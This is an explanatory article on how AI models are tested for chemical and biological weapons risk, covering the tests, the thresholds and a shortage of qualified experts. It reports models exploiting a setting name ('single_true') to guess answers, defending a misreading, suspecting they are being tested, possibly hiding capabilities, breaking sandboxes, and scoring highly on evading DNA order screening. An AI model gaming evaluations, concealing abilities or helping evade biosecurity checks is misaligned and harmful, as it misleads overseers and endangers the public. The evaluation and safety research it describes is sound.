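# The shortage of experts and laboratories for testing AI models' chemical and biological weapons risk

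## How AI models are tested for chemical and biological weapons risk

A chem-bio evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. The models tested are mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies run these tests before they release a new model and publish much of the outcome in a "system card", a long document that comes out with the model and describes its abilities and dangers. Outside organisations design some of the tests and run a few of them.

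The concern starts from the gap between wanting to carry out a mass attack and being able to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people with the motive rarely also have the skill and resources. Even a group with some skill can fail at a late step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it might have killed far more had the release gone as planned.

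A capable model could supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that the abilities that make a model useful in research could also help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats, or help skilled people make weapons. It adds that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says that after getting information from a model, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Testing that whole process is very hard, so testers rely on what Guerra calls "snapshots" of single steps.

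### What depends on the results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by dangerous capability, and the company does not deploy a model rated "High" until it judges that it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A test result can therefore delay a release, but more often it determines which safeguards accompany the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the protections that follow from a positive finding on known weapons: classifiers (programs that check exchanges in real time and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

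Developers also use the results to decide who can use which models, so a biologist may have to apply for access to a model with fewer restrictions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some biology and cybersecurity work, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which blocks less. OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model which it released only to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions in one test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra.

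Some of this testing now has a legal basis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm among the systemic risks that the company must manage. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. As part of that framework, it engages external evaluators (outside organisations that design or run tests).

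### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of exam questions with a marking key. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several. One has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and 36 experts took the test to provide a human score for comparison. For another benchmark, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and set three questions on each, all built around realistic mistakes. Another 12 PhD scientists supplied the human scores. OpenAI usually sets its threshold for concern at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A question benchmark needs a few dozen specialists for a short time at the start, and after that it can be run on a computer without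 a laboratory.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a model that refuses gets a low score however much it knows. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts each refusal as a right answer. The alternative is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version without the trained refusals. Anthropic does this for much of its chemical and biological work, and OpenAI does it for its tests of advanced biological design.

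Those design tests are still automatic, but using laboratory data makes them somewhat realistic. OpenAI obtained unpublished measurements from a company and from academic researchers, showed the model part of the data and asked it to predict the rest. The tests use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as dangerous ones. One involves an ordinary human protein, and another a virus that infects only bacteria. The tests are inexpensive because others had already done the experiments. Deciding what score should cause concern is much harder than it is for an exam, and OpenAI set a provisional threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

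In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model freely and judge how useful and how dangerous its answers are. Anthropic's reviewers for Mythos 5.1 came from chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rated the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves what a person can do. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) through 2 (saves an expert meaningful time) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). They also rated whether the plan would work, from 0 to 3. The biologists' median for uplift was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, it is hard to tell whether the chemists disagreed about the model or had asked it for different things. Red-teaming needs a handful of people whose judgement others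 will trust, some hours or days of their time, and few facilities beyond a secure computer.

An uplift trial compares people who use the model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet, instead of relying on an expert's impression. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) gave seven PhD chemists the model and three only the internet, and had them work independently on a plan for a novel chemical agent. Outside graders assessed the plans, and the chemists with the model did significantly better. Their plans looked plausible on paper, but the model could not resolve the remaining problems of physics and scale. The trial was small, and one unusually good or bad chemist among the three without the model could have changed the result considerably. Anthropic also calls the participants non-experts, apparently because a doctorate in chemistry does not make someone an expert in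 chemical weapons. In a parallel biological exercise, five teams drew up attack scenarios, each team consisting of a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic also runs a hybrid test that compares groups of people on a defensive task. Biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, have 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All the teams use the model, and the test compares plant-disease specialists with general microbiologists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic called its strongest sign that a model might replace rare expertise. When the company repeated the test with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The newer model is unlikely to have been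 worse at biology, and a reversal like this is about what one would expect with so few teams.

An uplift trial needs enough participants for a fair comparison, days or weeks of their time, and independent graders. It needs a laboratory only if the participants do experiments.

Wet-lab validation checks in a physical laboratory whether a model's advice or design works, whereas all the tests above can end with text or numbers on a screen. It matters because OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is hands-on laboratory work, which requires tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. The company draws on earlier wet-lab uplift studies, which run the uplift trial in a laboratory, and concedes that more of them might change its rating of Astra. Wet-lab validation takes weeks or months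 and requires trained staff and a laboratory equipped and approved for the work.

Developers do not run all four types of test on every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports only automated tests. The company left out red-teaming, uplift trials and other "resource-intensive" work with human participants because it did not think that Opus 5 went beyond Mythos 5, which it had already examined at length. That was a sensible choice, and it does not prove that Anthropic could not find the experts, but it does show that tests with human participants are the first to go when a company cuts back on testing.

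Chemical risk gets less attention than biological risk. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators of chemical risk too. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming on Opus 5, and its automated tests for that model were all biological. When Anthropic's system cards do include evidence on chemical weapons, as for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, it comes from people rather than automated tests.

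### Thresholds

Developers turn test results into decisions using capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before stricter rules apply. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with potentially catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of that kind. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that lets the team do without that specialist, from the design of the agent to its release, has crossed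 CB-2.

OpenAI's "High" level resembles CB-1. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes the definition of a High model as one that gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's definition measures this help against the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's definition of CB-1 names no such baseline. The commentary criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The next level, "Critical", covers models that help experts develop highly dangerous novel threats or that complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. These definitions may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising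 the framework, though it still applied the High label to GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

In practice, the lower thresholds no longer distinguish leading models from one another. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, though the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence. By July 2026, even the cheapest of three new models was treated as High, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic also finds it hard to say with confidence whether its models pass CB-1 and applies the safeguards anyway, an approach that leaves a company with less need for precise measurement.

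Measurement still matters at the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, again with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, highlights how much the finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. Some of this dependence is hard to avoid, because the people best able to recognise world-leading expertise in a model are the scarce specialists the threshold describes.

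### Who does the testing

AI developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for the work until August 2026, when the company dissolved the team and divided responsibility for biological risk and other dangers among other units, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*.

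Contractors and commercial partners provide expertise that the developers lack. The consultancy Deloitte provided a panel of biological red-teamers for Mythos 5 and, with the firm Signature Science, helped build two of Anthropic's long virology tasks. Frontier Design Group ran the crop-protection exercise. Gryphon Scientific wrote questions with OpenAI, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed design tests that both Anthropic and OpenAI use.

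The non-profit that comes up repeatedly is SecureBio, which works on pandemic preparedness. It produced the 322 virology questions, versions of which appear in both companies' system cards. It also tests models before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers, among other things, whether the model refused high-risk biological requests while still answering benign ones. RAND also tests models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify.

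Governments also have their own testers. Guerra says she was once part of a small federal team that red-teamed models on biological attacks. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute contributed to the Opus 5 card, though on hacking and the model's general conduct rather than on chemical or biological weapons.

### The argument for a shortage

The same few names turn up in the documents of rival companies, and the costliest tests rest on panels that would fit around a table. From observations like these one can build an argument that runs from the supply of experts to the power of those who employ them:

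1. Credible chem-bio evaluations need experts of a rare kind.
2. Few of those experts are both willing to do the work and permitted to do it.
3. Uplift trials and laboratories are costly.
4. So only a few groups can run credible tests. This follows if experts and money run out before anything else does; if developers share their helpful-only models with hardly anyone, the field would stay small however many experts there were.
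5. So those few groups gain influence over what counts as dangerous, provided that developers and regulators act on their findings and have nobody else to ask.

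## What makes a test credible

It is hard to judge whether credible chemical and biological evaluations need rare experts, because "credible" can mean several things. A test can fail in at least four ways, and a biologist or chemist can help with only some of them.

A test is valid if it gives high scores to models that would help an attacker and low scores to models that would not. To build such a test, someone must know which steps in making a weapon most people who try fail at, and which tasks can serve as proxies for those steps. That knowledge comes from specialists, and very few people have it for novel weapons.

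Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a trained refusal can make a capable model look weak, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Most elicitation work is AI engineering, and so is much of the work of catching scores that are too high. For example, OpenAI found a problem with a protein-binding test that could be spotted without a doctorate in biochemistry. Transcripts showed that some interim versions of its models had worked out how many right answers each question had, because the name of a software setting contained the phrase "single_true".

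A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as the model. Without one, a model's score of 52% could be very good or very bad. Baselines require a fair number of experts, but not rare ones. For a test on published laboratory protocols, OpenAI used 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

Outsiders also need a full report of how the developer ran the test. A patient non-specialist with a good checklist can check that the report is complete, though a specialist may have to decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

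### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's 322 virology questions are known as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Building the test took a lot of work by experts. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team looked for virologists with at least one year of graduate research, and those it recruited averaged almost six. It found some by email and others by talking to dozens of people at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. The 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

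The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it has supported the test and that developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the dataset.

SecureBio set the human baseline by giving each virologist questions from the areas they had named as specialities, but the virologists still averaged only 22.1%. Part of the reason is that each question has four to ten statements and is marked all-or-nothing. SecureBio also attributes the low score to the answer key, which records what several virologists agreed on. Individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus, whereas models were surprisingly good at it. A model that "beats the experts" on VCT is therefore better than a single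 virologist at predicting what a few virologists would agree on, which is useful in an adviser but falls short of being able to grow a virus.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% in 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Scores have kept rising, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now close behind the leaders. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models on a newer version of the test that has 279 questions. The report used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts had scored 21.1%.

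| Model | Tested by | Questions | Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | SecureBio | All 322 | None occurred | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | All 322 | Counted as wrong | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | All 322 | Counted as right | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | SecureBio, reported by OpenAI | Original version | Left out | 57.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | SecureBio, reported by OpenAI | Newer version | Left out | 57.7% |
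| GLM-5.2 | Reflection AI | 107 text-only, newer version | Counted as wrong | 56.4% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 107 text-only, newer version | Counted as wrong | 52.0% |

How refusals are handled alone changes Astra's score by more than seven points, more than the apparent progress from GPT-5.5 to Astra. Readers who compare scores from different reports without checking the test conditions can easily misjudge which model has more knowledge.

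### What a beaten benchmark can still rule out

While models scored below expert virologists on VCT, developers had an easy source of reassurance, because a model that could not match a virologist at troubleshooting was unlikely to replace one. Once a model outscores the virologists, that reassurance is gone, but the score does not show that the model can replace them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) makes this point about biological benchmarks in general. A poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a strong score is "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks nearly always leave out the complications of real work.

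A test can lose its power to reassure before it is saturated, which happens when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer show which model is better. VCT is not saturated. Astra scores far above OpenAI's threshold of concern of 31%, but a better model could still score higher. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, because the answer key may contain errors. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and at some point the key may be wrong more often than the model. OpenAI believes two of its other tests of laboratory knowledge may already be saturated and is considering retiring them.

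One response is to write harder questions. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and biologists with PhDs average less than 14%. SecureBio nevertheless measured scores of 53.2% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. Human scores are also becoming a weaker basis for comparison, since the only expert GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered just two questions.

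Harder tests also require rarer expertise. For a set of computer tasks on assembling viral DNA, SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a baseline of PhD biologists with at least two years of coding experience. Beyond a certain point, it is better to test what people can do with a model than what the model knows. This means relying on red-teaming, uplift trials and laboratory work, which all take much more expert time per model.

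Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, came to a similar view in June 2025 after reviewing the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Apart from VCT, the most common were LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which resembles a textbook quiz. Both were largely saturated. Some LAB-Bench questions ask the model to find an error that the test's makers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could read the correct protocol. WMDP has a section of 408 questions on chemistry, so the public evidence on chemical risk came mainly from the weakest of the three benchmarks.

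Developers had published too little about their other tests for Ho and Berg to judge them. In an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether such a score was possible. Fear of helping attackers might justify withholding the marking scheme, but hardly the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also point out that developers have an incentive to test lightly, and that four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about biological testing.

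Ho and Berg's last complaint is that the tests did not address the main reasons for scepticism. Some biologists argue that an amateur would lack the hands-on skill that comes only with practice, or could not get a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. On-screen questions test neither of these obstacles. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overrate hands-on skill, but they do not think laboratory trials would settle the question either. A trial with an easy task in a ready-made laboratory could exaggerate a model's help, while a short trial could understate what a determined group would achieve over many months. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely right to tighten its safeguards for Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out.

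### Reporting standards

Weak reporting is the easiest of these faults to correct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers describe their chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is a checklist of 28 items, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The items include the number of questions, an example question, the safeguards that were active during the test, how the developer recruited the human experts, and what result would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

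STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a developer that fully described a poor benchmark would score well. The first version scores only benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, which now matter most.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. For most of the benchmarks, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences in a group. Of the 23 items, 16 appeared at least partly in one or more of the reports, eight of them in full. Individual reports scored much lower. The Gemini report's highest score for any test was 5 of 19 applicable items, and the Opus 4 report's was 11 of 23.

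No report met the remaining seven items. None included an example question, full details of elicitation or a description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions. Only the Gemini report included a benchmark with a chemical part, so the comparison is much more informative about biology than about chemistry.

Two of the gaps substantially affected what a reader would conclude. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier form of the virology questions, in which the model picks a single right answer, and found no progress, as o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them in the format it recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The Gemini report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although for VCT they had to compare the model's score on the easier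 format with human scores on the harder one.

All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and they concede that other people might score some items differently. Reports may also have improved since spring 2025. OpenAI's system card for Astra uses SecureBio's recommended format, gives the number of virologists in the baseline and explains how the company set its threshold.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

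SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its detailed account shows what a careful outside test can achieve in a week. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions, but the model still had its trained refusals, so SecureBio was not testing a helpful-only model.

The question benchmarks gave the clearest results. On VCT, the newer version scored higher than every virologist in the baseline and every model SecureBio had previously tested. It also beat every expert on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens. It rarely refused to answer, so it almost certainly had the knowledge these tests cover.

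The results were less clear when SecureBio gave the model biological software and asked it to carry out tasks. In a nine-part exercise on protein design, the model refused so often that the few remaining attempts supported no firm conclusion. In some cases, the model declined, suggested a safer alternative and then produced work that met many of the original criteria. An automated count of refusals would overstate how safe such a model is, so someone who understands the task has to read the transcripts.

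Three of SecureBio's own PhD scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking to the model to find out how willing it was to answer high-risk questions and how much it knew about dual-use biology (biology that could serve medicine or weapons). This let them try things that no benchmark includes. Given the samples and the aim of an unpublished study, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those the researchers had done, and it correctly interpreted two of the study's figures. The scientists also caught it misreading a paper and defending the mistake until they pointed it out, whereas a novice would probably have believed it.

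The scientists got a good idea of how willing the model was to help. It tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would limit the model's value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. The scientists found it harder to establish how much the model knew, because it refused most often in the specialist fields of two of the three, where they were best placed to judge its answers. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals, and differences between the two models' safeguards made it difficult to compare the model with GPT-5.4.

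The testers also had only twenty-two hours in total, about seven per person, which is less than half of what Anthropic gives each team in its crop-protection exercise. Seven hours is enough for an experienced virologist to form an opinion of a model, but probably not to work through a long project with it and find out where its advice fails.

SecureBio got further with GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, when OpenAI also provided a helpful-only version. SecureBio says its experts found that this version gave other experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed a person's judgement. On a test of whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders, the ordinary version refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a record. Even a highly qualified tester would have learned nothing about that ability from the ordinary version alone.

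### Whether automated benchmarks are enough

One argument against needing all this expert time is that automated benchmarks are cheap and consistent, and anyone with the questions can repeat them. They can also cover more models than any red-teaming panel could. Reflection AI ran 13 models through each of its biological benchmarks three times. SecureBio maintains a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all run in the same way.

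Models have not beaten every automated test, which also supports the objection. OpenAI uses four biological design tests for its Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all of them. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Cheap tests like these can still show that a model falls short, which VCT no longer can.

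These tests still depend on experts, whose opinions helped to set the thresholds, so a score below a threshold is only as reassuring as their judgement is sound. Laboratory data is also hard to replace with a program's predictions when marking a model's answers. OpenAI is retiring an older test that marked a model's DNA designs against another program's predictions, partly because a rising score might mean only that the model had learned to imitate the program's mistakes.

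Direct evidence shows that, for the lower thresholds, a model's own score is a poor guide to what people can do with it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a Scale AI study in which novices using models scored 28% on VCT, more than the experts' 22% but only about half what the latest models scored by themselves. In a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 people with little experience in biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus, and those with AI models did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

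SecureBio has evidence that points the other way. The summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by one of its researchers, says that the team checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that the models' abilities carry over. Both findings can be true, because a beginner can fail even with a sound protocol, and a benchmark score gives little indication of how skilled the user will be.

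Cheap benchmarks are good enough for comparing models, clearing weak ones and deciding when to be cautious. A developer that wants to show that a high-scoring model is less dangerous than its score suggests needs stronger evidence, as does a regulator that wants to check that claim.

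## Who is qualified to test, and who is willing

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, which include chemical and biological weapons. A code of practice sets out what a competent tester should be able to show. The European Commission calls the code voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on testers. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

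### What the European code requires

The rules are in two appendices to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which came out in July 2025. Appendix 3.4 applies to every team that tests a model, including the developer's own. The team has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications, and one of them may be enough:

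- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published test method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

On a generous reading of the code, a virologist who finished her doctorate last month qualifies, and so does an engineer whose published benchmark other developers have adopted. The code does not specify whether the virologist must also know how an attack might work, and a stricter reader could object that without this knowledge, growing viruses is hardly "relevant" to weapons.

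Appendix 3.4 also says developers should give testers enough time and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. As an example of enough time, the code gives at least 20 business days in most cases. SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5 and no access to a helpful-only version.

Appendix 3.5 sets stricter requirements for external evaluators. They need significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in testing models. They must have suitable information security and agree to protect any of the developer's commercial secrets they need to see. The experience requirement favours organisations that already do this work, since a newcomer can hardly gain experience until a developer gives it access.

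Signatories to the code must use external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than another that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

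No developer appears to have said publicly that it used this second excuse. That is weak evidence that none has used it, because developers report what they did under the code to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, not to the public.

The excuse closely resembles one in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week public call found no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati thought this would allow for the field's youth and assure new organisations that they would have work. But the exemption can also create an incentive to find no one. The clause does not specify what the call must offer, and one with poor pay and an awkward deadline would attract few applicants even if many assessors were qualified.

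The qualifications an evaluator needs are also unsettled. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for 15 July, on the qualifications and independence external evaluators should have. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers therefore had to choose evaluators for a year before the Commission could penalise them, and for most of that year they did not know what standard it would apply.

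MCNAIR found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy. Outsiders had helped design and run the chemical and biological tests, but MCNAIR wanted an outside party to reach its own verdict. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic could not find anyone suitable or did not ask.

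### How many people have the skills

The largest pool is trained biologists and chemists. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, or roughly 300,000 over a 30-year career. That figure overstates the number of people still in research, because many leave, but it omits chemists and everyone trained in other countries.

Hands-on experience with the relevant methods is rarer. SecureBio found 68 virologists for VCT largely by email and at a single conference, so there must be many more. There are probably thousands worldwide, though this is also an estimate. The experts' low scores on VCT suggest that their knowledge is also narrow.

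People who have worked in weapons programmes are much harder to find. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, so a scientist who joined it that year at 25 would now be 82. Most people who understand the subject today learned it through defensive work on detection, protection, medical treatment or arms control.

In chemical defence, some people have recent practical experience with real agents, because the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons only in 2023. Many of them work for governments or their contractors, which makes them hard to count. They may also be hard to hire, because they can need their employer's permission to work for an AI company and a security clearance can limit what they do there. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 nevertheless included specialists in chemical and biological defence, and Anthropic's *Strategic warning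 for AI risk* says that the company worked with "world-class biodefense experts" when it tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The last group is the people who can also design tests of AI models. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended a workshop for evaluators in December 2024, but the workshop covered every kind of systemic risk. Far fewer organisations are credited with chemical or biological work in system cards, and the same ones recur. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers for the model that Anthropic released in November: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, and Frontier Design had also worked on the previous two Mythos models.

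Test design is also becoming more specialised. Under the code, testers should minimise the risk that a model will deceive them, for example by hiding what it can do. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. A biologist would have little idea how to tell whether such suspicion had distorted a result.

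A team can split these skills among its members, so it matters less that there may be very few people who are both virologists and AI engineers. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and it pairs a biologist with a model specialist in its exercises. The code also sets its requirements for the team as a whole. Pairing cannot replace knowledge of weapons in the same way, because at least one team member must still have it.

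### The panels behind published tests

The number of experts in each published test gives a better idea of what developers use. Most of the figures below come from developers' and evaluators' own documents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an older Anthropic trial that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026, gives the size of an earlier red-teaming panel. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for the November model.

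| Test | People | What they did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 68 virologists | Wrote the questions | SecureBio |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 experts | Took the test | OpenAI |
| Scientists' own laboratory procedures | 12 PhD scientists | Took the test | OpenAI |
| Published laboratory protocols | 19 PhD scientists | Took the test | OpenAI |
| RNA design task | 57 specialists in biology and machine learning | Took the test | Anthropic |
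| Weapon-acquisition trial, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Drafted plans with or without a model | Future of Life Institute |
| Chemical trial, Mythos 5 | 10 PhD chemists | Drafted plans with or without the model | Anthropic |
| Attack scenarios, Mythos 5 | 15, including 5 PhD biologists | Drafted plans with the model | Anthropic |
| Crop protection, Mythos 5 | 6 PhD biologists, plus model specialists | Devised a defence with the model | Anthropic |
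| Crop protection, Mythos 5.1 | 5 PhD biologists, plus model specialists | Devised a defence with the model | Anthropic |
| Two exercises, Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants in each | Worked on a set problem with the model | thezvi |
| Red-teaming, April 2026 | At least 12 experts | Judged the model | *Section 2* |
| Chemical red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 | 3 experts | Judged the model | Anthropic |
| Pre-release test of GPT-5.5 | 3 PhD scientists | Judged the model | SecureBio |

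Adding up the numbers in these rows could count the same person more than once. Anthropic confirms that some of its biology red-teamers assessed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The cards do not name the participants, so outsiders cannot tell how much other panels overlap, including panels at rival companies.

Most of the larger counts are of people who wrote questions or took a test. Dyno Therapeutics has tested 57 specialists from the US labour market on the RNA task since 2018. Anthropic says Dyno marked the models by the rubric it uses for "human candidates", which suggests that the specialists were job applicants. A company that already recruits biologists can build a human baseline at almost no extra cost.

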